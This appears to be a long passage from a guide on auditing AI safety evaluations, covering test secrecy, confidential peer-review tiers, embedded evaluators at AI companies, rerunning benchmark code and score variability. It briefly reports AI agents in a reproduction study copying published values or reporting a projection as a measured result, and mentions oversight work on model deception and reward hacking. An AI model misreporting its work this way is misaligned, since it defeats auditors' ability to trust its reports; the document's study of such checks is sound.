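Keeping a test private also doesn't stop its owner, the company with the strongest interest in a good score, from training on it. Secrecy protects the test only from rival developers and from accidental collection off the web. If the test were published, outsiders could at least write new prompts of the same kind and compare the results. A model that refuses 94% of the published prompts but only 70% of equally difficult new ones has probably learned the test.

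Contamination is already a reason to replace tests regularly, and a developer could publish each test when it stops using it. Readers could then check old scores, though they might have to wait a year or two. A test that is never published may contain wrong answers or badly worded questions that distort every score anyone reports on it.

The other reasons for secrecy cover only some of the files. Questions about nerve agents are hazardous to publish, but the temperature setting and the script that averages the verdicts are not. A competitor would probably gain little from learning a token limit. Developers can also design tests so that outsiders can check them. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention that Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents instead of the live web, which changes, so that the results would be reproducible.

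Others also reuse published tests. If more organisations could run a developer's safety tests, far fewer results would depend on a single organisation's report. Once files are public, a company can't end an awkward investigation by withdrawing access.

The argument for withholding is convincing for weapons questions and detailed attack methods. It is fairly strong for the prompts in a test that is still in use, at least until a replacement exists. It is weak for graders, settings, aggregation scripts and item-by-item verdicts with the sensitive text removed. An auditor who gets a general refusal should therefore ask the developer for a reason for withholding each file.

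### How scientists check confidential data

Scientists have long faced a similar problem with tax, census and medical records, which the law often forbids them to publish. One solution is a secure facility. At the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, approved researchers analyse confidential government records, and staff review the output before it leaves. A second researcher can apply for access to the same records and run the first researcher's code on them.

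Certification services rerun code on confidential data on behalf of readers who can't access it. In France, a secure centre called CASD holds many confidential government datasets, including tax records. Reviewers from cascad, an agency that certifies scientific code and data, can rerun an author's code there and issue a certificate that records how closely the results match. Readers then know that someone other than the author got the published numbers from the data.

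Journal data editors can arrange a check too. The American Economic Association requires authors who can't share their data to supply the code and explain how others can apply for the data. Its data editor can ask someone who already has access to run the code.

Much of this would work for AI evaluations. A secure facility could hold the saved replies to a set of dangerous prompts while an outsider reran the grader on them. In the French system, though, a government body usually holds the data, a researcher makes the claim, and cascad checks it. An AI developer both makes the claim and holds the materials, so it can decide who checks its work and what they see. Developers also retire models, so someone would have to preserve the version behind each score for as long as the score might need checking.

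### A three-tier system for safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose adding confidential checking to peer review at NeurIPS. They point to ethics boards that review identifiable patient data and security teams that examine a software flaw before anyone publishes it. Authors would put each safety claim into one of three tiers, and reviewers could challenge the choice.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
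|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially raise the risk of harm | Prompts, code, scoring rules, version identifiers and instructions for a rerun | A full empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication would create a material risk, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | A strong but qualified conclusion |
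| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, not a decision to release |

Under the proposal, authors may withhold evidence, but they must then weaken their claim. A company that shows its evidence to nobody could still mention the result, but it could not claim that the result puts its model below a danger threshold.

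For most controlled claims about dangerous capabilities, a panel of five to seven people would examine the materials on a secure system that allows no local copies and logs every access. National AI safety institutes, independent evaluators or university laboratories would host the reviews. The conference's senior organisers would choose the host, so authors could not pick a lenient one. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on how well the evidence supports the claim.

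An invented submission shows what the panel might contribute. Its authors claim that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The panel accepts the claim with caveats. The model judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors left that error out of their threshold calculation. They also tested the model without agent software and did not check whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test. Readers could not have learned any of this from the summary score alone. The authors also report that refusals rose from 71% to 94% on a public set of prompts, which anyone could rerun.

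The proposal does not explicitly require the panel to rerun the evaluation, as a cascad reviewer would. A panel could therefore find the method sound and miss a bug in the code. Asking the panel to rerun at least the grader on the saved outputs would improve the proposal with little extra work.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections, some more successfully than others. They answer the complaint that safety-sensitive information can't be released by saying that the controlled tier doesn't require public release. This answer works for the invented weapons prompts, but they also cite live tests of weapons assistance as too sensitive even for confidential review. In such cases the proposal only stops authors from overclaiming, so some of the most serious claims would remain unchecked.

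A second objection is that AI companies don't need a conference's approval and can publish elsewhere. The reply is that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. This is probably true of research methods, but less true of claims that a particular model is safe to release, which companies usually make in system cards that no conference reviews. Even if NeurIPS adopted the whole scheme, the scheme would not cover most of the documents that an auditor of safety results wants to check.

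Critics might add that stricter rules would drive companies away from peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that companies already combine public reports with redactions and private briefings, so under the scheme they would fit existing practice into a standard format. They also argue that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't meet even the controlled standard. But readers would learn this only if the company submitted the paper.

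Another objection is that reproducing a laboratory test gives little evidence about a model in public use, where people and conditions keep changing. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and use the scope statement to tell readers which system they tested and under what conditions. This seems right, since an auditor needs to know what a score measured before asking how far it generalises.

The last objection is that panel members could leak secrets or be too close to the companies. The proposed safeguards include fixed three-year terms, access logs, and recusal for anyone who has collaborated with the authors in the past five years. There may not be enough qualified people to meet these conditions. METR, for instance, is listed as a possible host but has recently worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a strict reading of the recusal rule could keep its staff off papers from all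 four.

The scheme would start with a checklist in the first year, followed by a confidential pilot of at most five papers in the second. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the pilot would take 200 to 300 hours of panel time, or 40 to 60 hours per paper. Many system cards contain far more claims than a typical paper, so reviewing a whole system card in a similar way could take several times as long.

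### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally. Auditors of evaluation code have a simpler reason to work on site, because the code, its authors and the logs are there.

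Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has instead given a METR team what it calls employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

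OpenAI followed in November with a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that covers Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator gets what OpenAI thinks its assessment needs, which can include model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

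The terms differ in how much the company controls what the evaluators publish.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, earlier terms | One internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October 2026 | Six people with employee-like access | No veto, but can require redactions |
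| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Can request redactions of confidential information and a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks, reviewing alignment evaluations | Can request redactions of confidential information and a delay |

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in predefined categories, but that the company decides what falls into them. METR says Anthropic had broader power over METR's November publications and could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material.

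*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but may not object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Under these terms, an auditor who hears from an engineer that a grader has a bug would need to find the bug in the code before reporting it, unless OpenAI formally confirmed it.

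Broad formal powers to redact do not necessarily lead to heavy redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier terms. Anthropic could have blocked the whole review but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and was based on much deeper access. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

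The most likely explanation is that deeper access gave METR more confidential material to write about. But the redactions make its conclusions harder to check. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to rely on its judgement.

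Most of these projects assess risks or look for bad behaviour in models, and few try to reproduce published scores. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to an audit of evaluation code. Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they detect deception and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Goodfire's work is further from an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

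All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but independence is also hard to maintain when that company grants access and decides on redactions. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A public body that could require access would bring AI evaluation closer to the French system, in which whoever makes a claim does not control the evidence for it.

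## Installing and running the code

Once the auditor has the files, they have to complete a run on a different machine from the one that produced the published score, so that they have a new score to compare with the old one. Missing packages and wrong file paths stopped many of the scripts and notebooks in audits of scientific code, and AI safety benchmarks have the same faults.

### A procedure for the first run

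The auditor should start with a clean machine, physical or virtual, and write down its operating system, processor, graphics cards and drivers. They should then install the commit that produced the published score. If the developer didn't record that commit, the best guess is the last one before the date of the run.

The auditor next installs the library versions that the developer lists. If the list gives names without version numbers, the auditor can use the versions that were current when the developer ran the test. A command such as "pip freeze" then prints every installed Python library with its version. The auditor should save that output, because the developer's list often leaves out libraries that other libraries require.

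Someone else's code can also do damage, so the auditor should run it where it can't reach their own files, using an access key with a spending limit. A faulty retry loop could send the refusal test's 100 prompts thousands of times. Trying a handful of prompts first is cheaper. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, written for contributors to the collection, suggests using a fast, cheap model for early testing and trying about ten samples before a full run.

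The auditor should set a time limit before starting and report it, because "did not run" means that the code did not run within that limit. A second person should repeat the work on an identical clean machine without seeing the first person's notes. If both get stuck at the same line, the fault is probably in the materials. If only one does, comparing their logs will usually show why.

Both people need to log every change they make, with the file, the line and the reason. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng et al., 2026), a system in which AI agents prepare research code for others to rerun, sorts changes into execution fixes, correctness fixes and convenience changes. In the refusal test, updating an outdated call to the provider's software would be an execution fix. Adding "I won't" to the grader's list of phrases would be a correctness fix, and it would change the score. Correctness fixes should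 stay out of the first run, which has to show what the supplied code does. The auditor can make them in a separate copy and report both results.

A case from Wang and colleagues shows why it helps to report results from the code both as released and after repair. The released code for a paper on shrinking neural networks gave all 10,000 test images the same label. The error measure was 8.898, compared with 2.303 in the paper, and fell to 2.288 after the agents corrected the labels. An auditor who reported only the first run would have cast doubt on a published number that was probably sound, while reporting only the second would have hidden a serious bug in how the released code loaded the images.

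### How often safety benchmarks run

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied much of this procedure to safety benchmarks for language models. They searched for every benchmark on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model processes) and hallucination (plausible but false output). They found 31 papers from 30 November 2022 to 1 November 2024, 27 of which had a public repository. For comparison, they collected 382 non-benchmark papers on the same topics.

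Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately tried to run the example scripts in each benchmark repository. They worked on one server with four A100 graphics cards, followed the instructions provided, and spent at most four hours per repository on setup and debugging. The manual work took more than 220 person-hours. When their results differed, the team counted the better one.

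The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts.

| Outcome | Benchmarks | Share of all 31 | Share of the 24 with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran as supplied | 12 | 39% | 50% |
| Ran after fixes | 9 | 29% | 37.5% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| No usable code | 7 | 23% | n/a |

In their discussion, Chu and colleagues say that 61% of the repositories need modifications before they can run. But that figure counts every benchmark that did not run as supplied, including seven with no code to modify and three that the testers never managed to run. The share that ran only after fixes was 29%. Of the benchmarks that came with code, half ran as supplied and seven in eight ran eventually.

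The two testers mostly agreed on which repositories ran. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.704. The published agreement statistics imply that they agreed on 22 of the 24 repositories, and that one tester got 21 running and the other 19. A single tester could therefore have reported a success rate of either 79% or 87.5% for the same code.

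The most common faults were library versions that didn't match and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. All the repositories that never ran failed because of setup problems like these, and none because the example took too long. Only 5 of the 24 installation guides were flawless. Another 4 worked but left out version numbers, 14 had problems, and one benchmark had no useful guide. When the testers succeeded, they needed about two hours on average, including the script's running time. In a survey by the same team, 32 of 42 safety researchers said they typically spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository is usable, so many of them might have given up.

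Chu and colleagues examined one cause in detail, a change to OpenAI's Python library. Version 1.0 replaced the commands that send a prompt to a model, so code that uses the old commands fails with the new version. Of the 27 repositories, 21 use this library. Four of those use the old commands without specifying a version, and two mix old and new commands, so no single version works for those two.

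One of the two testers repaired these repositories by rewriting the commands according to OpenAI's migration guide. The other added code that translated old commands into new ones or altered the library itself. Both repairs worked. Chu and colleagues worry that groups making different repairs will publish scores that aren't comparable. This is plausible, but they didn't measure whether the repairs changed any score. An auditor can check by recording the exact request that each repaired version sends for the same prompt. If the requests are identical, the repair is unlikely to have affected the result.

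The team found no significant improvement over time in how often benchmark code ran. Among benchmarks with code, 87.5% of those from the second half of 2023 ran, compared with 83.3% from the first half of 2024. With so few benchmarks, the analysis could easily have missed a real change. It also covers no papers after November 2024, so it doesn't show whether newer benchmarks, which more often test agents and need more elaborate software, are easier or harder to run.

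Chu and colleagues also used citations per day to estimate how widely other researchers adopt each benchmark. Benchmarks with runnable code had significantly more citations than those without accessible code, but benchmarks whose code needed fixes did not. Author prominence had an even stronger association with citations per day. The correlation with the highest h-index (a measure of how much others cite a researcher's work) among a paper's authors was 0.71. But only three benchmarks had code that never ran, so the study can't show whether broken code gets fewer citations than working code. Popular benchmarks may also run better because their users report faults.

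### What code-quality scores detect

Adoption was not significantly related to the coding-style scores that Chu and colleagues computed with Pylint and Radon, two programs that examine code without running it. Pylint checks for errors and poor style, such as undefined names, unused imports and missing documentation, and gives a score of up to 10. Radon measures complexity by counting the independent paths through the code, and estimates how easy the code is to maintain on a scale from 0 to 100. The benchmarks averaged 5.9 on Pylint, and the comparison papers averaged 5.2.

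These tools can't check whether an evaluation score measures what it is supposed to measure. The text-match grader in the refusal test could be one tidy, documented line that does very well on both Pylint and Radon, and it would still accept the false refusal on prompt 37. An untidy script with a poor style score might grade all 100 replies correctly.

Static measures don't reliably predict whether code will run. The benchmark repositories averaged 0.11 static errors each, or about three errors in 27 repositories, yet half of those with code did not run as supplied. Most of the problems came from library versions and missing files rather than the code itself. An auditor might run Pylint because it takes seconds and can find an undefined name before the program crashes on it, but a high score isn't evidence about the result.

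### What pinning and containers can't preserve

Authors can prevent many of these failures by listing the exact version of every library, called pinning. A container also keeps the software working if someone removes a library version from the internet. Either method would have prevented the four failures caused by an unspecified version of OpenAI's library. Only one of the benchmark repositories offered a container.

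Pinned software can still fail on new hardware. In one of the papers that Wang and colleagues used, an agent could not install image-processing libraries that worked with its H100 graphics cards. A later agent succeeded with instructions for building the libraries for those cards. Code in a container will still fail if it downloads a dataset from a web page that no longer exists.

The more serious limit for AI evaluations is that the model often runs on someone else's computers, so a container can't preserve it. The container can preserve the refusal test exactly as it was when the model scored 94%, including the software that sends prompts to the provider. If the provider has since withdrawn the model, the test returns an error. If the provider has changed the model but kept the name, the test runs normally and may return 88%, and nothing on the auditor's machine shows why.

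This affects many safety benchmarks, since 21 of the 27 repositories that Chu and colleagues examined use OpenAI's library. Audits can miss the problem if they exclude affected papers. Wang and colleagues, for instance, dropped 4 of their 50 sampled papers because the experiments needed access to closed models.

Some model names include a date, as in "claude-opus-4-1-20250805", while others, such as "gpt-5-nano", don't. A dated name makes it clearer which version the developer tested, but the provider may still withdraw that version. If the developer has published the model's weights, the auditor can store a copy and keep using it. Otherwise, the auditor can ask the developer to run the old model privately, which is possible only if the developer has kept it.

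If no one can run the model, an auditor can reproduce the published number only from the saved replies. The text-match grader in the refusal test will work on them indefinitely. A model judge may not, because its provider can withdraw it too, and grading the replies with a different judge is a new measurement. The audit's results should list "model withdrawn" separately from failed runs, because a withdrawal is not the code's fault and counting it as a failure would make old evaluations look worse written than they were.

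### Maintaining a shared collection

Research groups have little reason to keep old benchmark code working. Chu and colleagues point out that reviewers and citations reward new findings, while broken code often wastes the time of junior researchers with no influence over the people who wrote it. A shared collection of benchmarks can take over the maintenance. Inspect Evals says on a funding page that without it, people would have to use unmaintained research code, and lists the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and METR among its users.

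The inspect_evals collection began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into cohorts to add more. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection. By May 2026, it had more than 120 evaluations, and the maintainers stopped accepting code for new ones.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons. Evaluations need fixed library versions to give stable results, but they were all in one package, so two evaluations couldn't use different versions of the same library. The maintainers also checked each submission thoroughly, which delayed contributors and became too much work as the collection grew.

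New evaluations now stay in their authors' repositories, and inspect_evals lists them in a register. Each entry points to one commit, so later changes to the code don't affect users until someone updates the entry. Users install each evaluation separately, which ends the conflicts between libraries.

However, entries in the register have to meet fewer requirements than those in the old collection did. The Inspect Evals user guide describes an automated review in which Claude reads the code of each new entry. To pass the "runnability" check, a task file only has to import Inspect and define a task with a dataset and a scorer, so code can pass and still crash. Entries no longer have to meet the maintainers' other guidelines, including those on validity and scoring. The pinned commit preserves the code, but its authors have to keep it working, and they face the incentives that Chu and colleagues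 describe.

The evaluations that remain in the main package are still changing. The maintainers released version 0.22.0 on 25 September 2026 (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, 2026) and version 0.30.0 on 23 November. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, the middle number goes up when they add features, and a corrected scorer may change only the last number. Naming the package is therefore not enough to identify a test. Each task also has its own version, which contributors should raise whenever a change could affect results. One sample entry in the policy records a fix to how StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test, selects its judge model.

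Even the full package number doesn't determine the version of every library installed with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) lists 15 required libraries, only one of them with an exact version. Most of the others have a minimum version, so installing the same release with pip next year could bring in newer libraries. One evaluation already fails on Python 3.13 and later because a library it needs isn't installed there. An auditor should install the release that the developer used, with the developer's own list of library versions if there is one. Running the current release as well can show whether later fixes would have changed the score.

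### AI agents that rerun code

Installing old software suits AI agents well because the work is tedious and the results are easy to check. Three studies from 2026 measured how well agents do related tasks, from reading code to writing a new analysis.

The cheapest check is to have an agent read the code without running it. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 1,149 machine-learning papers and 7,553 problems that people had reported when they tried to use the code. They gave agents the paper and the code, hid the reports, and asked for the ten most likely obstacles. On papers from a 2026 conference, the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one problem related to a reported one for 89.7% of papers, and exactly the reported problem for 59.7%. It cost $1.26 per run on average, and the other agents cost between $0.22 and $4.07.

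The results look worse when each reported problem is counted separately, with the best agent exactly identifying 25.4% of them. It was better at finding missing files and mismatched settings than at finding crashes late in a run or wrong numbers that appear without an error message. GPT-5.5 also judged whether the findings, including its own, matched the reports, which may have favoured it.

False alarms seem uncommon, but the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues gave the agents code in which someone had fixed a reported problem, and the best agent still reported that problem for 3.5% of papers. This figure excludes false alarms about anything else. The team also reviewed 89 top-ranked findings that matched no report, and found concrete evidence in the files for every one. Having an agent read the code costs about a dollar, so it is worth doing before a person spends hours on installation.

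Wang and colleagues had agents install the code and run the experiments. From 36 papers at another 2026 conference, they selected 1,029 published numbers that people had already reproduced. An agent had 24 hours and eight H100 graphics cards for each paper. It succeeded on a number if its result was close enough to the results of five human reruns and a separate AI auditor found no improper shortcut. The agents worked from either the papers' released code or a package that another agent had prepared, containing repaired code, installation scripts, a launcher for each experiment and a written guide.

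| Model | Success with released code | API cost per paper | Success with prepared package | API cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | $88 | 91.6% | $70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | $48 | 93.3% | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | $97 | 94.7% | $80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | $11 | 90.8% | $9 |

The costs cover only the rerunning agent's use of the model, not the graphics cards, the auditing or the preparation of the package. On average, agents succeeded 76.4% of the time with released code and 92.6% with a package. These rates apply only to numbers that people could reproduce. Of the 1,463 numbers the team started with, 12.5% came out different when people reran the code, missing files or faulty code blocked another 12.7%, and 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted access. If all of those count as failures, the 76.4% falls to about 54%.

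Preparing a package cost about $140 per paper. For the three Claude models, the savings would cover this only after 8 to 13 reruns of the full set, so a package makes more financial sense for a popular benchmark than for a single audit. The higher success rate may still justify the cost. In a smaller test with Sonnet 5, removing any one of the package's four parts lowered the success rate, by between 3.1 percentage points for the launchers and 5.2 for the repaired code. A developer who wants outsiders to be able to rerun a safety test should probably supply all four parts.

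An agent can report the right number without measuring it. In the first round of tests with released code, the AI auditor rejected 330 of the 3,473 matching results (9.5%). It rejected 20% of those from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The violations included copying a value, replacing the measurement with something else, and calculating the wrong statistic, so some may have been honest mistakes. In one case, an agent measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206, a projection for a larger dataset. Two people checked 818 results by hand and found 39 invalid, 31 of which the AI auditor had caught.

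The agents could see the published numbers while they worked and could be tempted to match them. An auditor can remove that temptation by deleting the published 94% score from everything the agent receives, and by accepting a new score only with the saved outputs and logs that support it. An agent could then reasonably make one of the two independent attempts, and a person could make the other.

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a claim, the data and the article from each of 180 social science studies, but not the original code, so the agents had to write their own analysis. Each study got five runs, each limited to $5. Among the 169 studies with a usable result, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the original conclusion in 80%, but its estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published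 effect in only 24%.

Although the title refers to reproducibility, an agent that chooses its own analysis is doing something closer to a robustness check. A mismatch may mean only that the agent made a different reasonable choice. Removing the methods section from the article barely changed the match rate, which suggests that the agents weren't following the original procedure closely. The low 24% figure therefore doesn't measure how well agents rerun code.

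The same approach could still be useful in an audit of evaluation code. An agent could write its own grader from the 100 saved replies and the written definition of a refusal, without seeing the developer's grader. If the two graders classified the reply to prompt 37 differently, a person could then read it.

None of the three studies measured how well agents rerun safety evaluations of hosted models. Agents fixed many outdated libraries and broken paths in other research code, so they can probably fix the ones Chu and colleagues found, but they can't restore a model that its provider has withdrawn.

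## Deciding whether a rerun matches the published score

In audits of scientific code, a match usually means the same number up to rounding, sometimes with an allowance of 10% or 15%. This standard works because a statistical analysis of a fixed dataset should give the same result every time. It also works when an auditor regrades the saved replies from the refusal test, since any score other than 94 would mean the grader or the file of replies has changed.

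A rerun that generates new replies needs a different rule, because the score can change even when the setup stays the same. Some of the difference between two scores is random, and averaging over more runs reduces it. The rest comes from differences in the provider, scaffold or machine that change the model's expected score, and repeating the run doesn't remove it.

### Random variation between runs

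A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and at any temperature above zero the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same prompt therefore usually produce different replies.

Replies often differ between runs at temperature zero because of rounding, even though the software always takes the most probable token. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran the same model at temperature zero on two machines, and the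 outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens.

Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, studied how these effects vary with the type and number of graphics cards and with the batch size, the number of requests processed together. An auditor who uses a hosted model controls none of these. The batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, identifies this changing load as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent outputs.

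Engineers can rewrite the calculations so that batch size no longer affects the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slowed SGLang, a program for running models, by about 34% on average. Someone with the model's weights could use the rewritten calculations to make their own runs repeatable, but they would reproduce the replies the developer got only if the developer had used the same calculations on similar hardware.

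Rounding has larger consequences for agents, because an early difference affects every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. The study tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures each, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst runs of a combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero didn't help much, as four of the combinations show.

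| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

In one task, an agent had to add a method to the Paginator class. The agent's first 93 tokens were the same in two runs at temperature zero. Then, in the first run, the agent wrote that it would search for the class, and in the second, that it would check the source code. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

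The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by more than about 4 points one time in twenty. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about 9 runs of each agent to reliably detect a true difference of 2 points, and 36 for a difference of 1 point.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the auditor wants to study the model at low temperature, because doing so can change the expected score. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell 11 points when the temperature went from 1.0 to zero. If an auditor had rerun the evaluation at zero to check a score published at 1.0, the result would have looked like a serious failure to reproduce.

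### Providers, scaffolds and machines

A model's score can depend on which provider runs it, even when every provider uses the same public weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, tested several open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. It ran each model four times through each provider and kept everything else constant. Every model's score differed between providers.

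Many of the causes were ordinary faults. Some providers rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, and some returned empty or truncated replies. One provider never received the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted calls that still failed after retries as wrong answers, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores. Providers also had more trouble with newly released models than with established ones, which is a problem for safety audits because people most want new models' scores checked.

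The programming interface can also change the score. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one most providers support.

For agents, the scaffold can have a larger effect than many of these faults. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The effect isn't always so large. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. It measured the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an agent succeeds at it half the time.

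METR recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of its data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with METR's own scaffold in 50.7% of them. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex in only 14.5%, so METR's scaffold probably did slightly better there, but neither difference was significant. METR concludes only that the scaffold doesn't make a huge difference on its tasks, and the comparison was too noisy to rule out a moderate one. Because the scaffold's effect varies so much between tests, an auditor should rerun an agent test in the developer's scaffold before trying any other.

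Agents also need memory and processing power to run the programs they write. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it used more memory than the benchmark specified, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed the limit briefly. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in six configurations, from strict limits to none.

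| Resources | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | n/a |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising memory to as much as three times the specified amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. In one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis libraries. Under strict limits they run out of memory before writing any solution code, while a model that does the mathematics with Python's built-in tools can still succeed. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

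Anthropic suggests scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched. That is a sensible default for coding agents, but it is based on a few benchmarks and shouldn't be applied as a tolerance to every evaluation. A rerun with no memory limit could score 6 points too high, and a rerun through a faulty provider could score too low by a much larger margin.

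How long a model reasons before answering can matter for safety tests in particular. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and checked whether the model had become more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An auditor who shortens the reasoning to save money may therefore get a different safety score even though the model hasn't changed.

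### How far apart two scores can be

GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because it is small and widely used. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%. To decide whether 6 points is a lot, an auditor can start with the standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from its long-run value. For a proportion p measured on n questions, it is

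√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.77 and n = 198, the standard error is 3.0 points. If two runs are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times larger, or 4.2 points. The gap between 74% and 80% is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, short of the roughly 2 conventionally required for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. Epoch AI also found no significant difference, and saw similar variation when it repeated runs with the same implementation.

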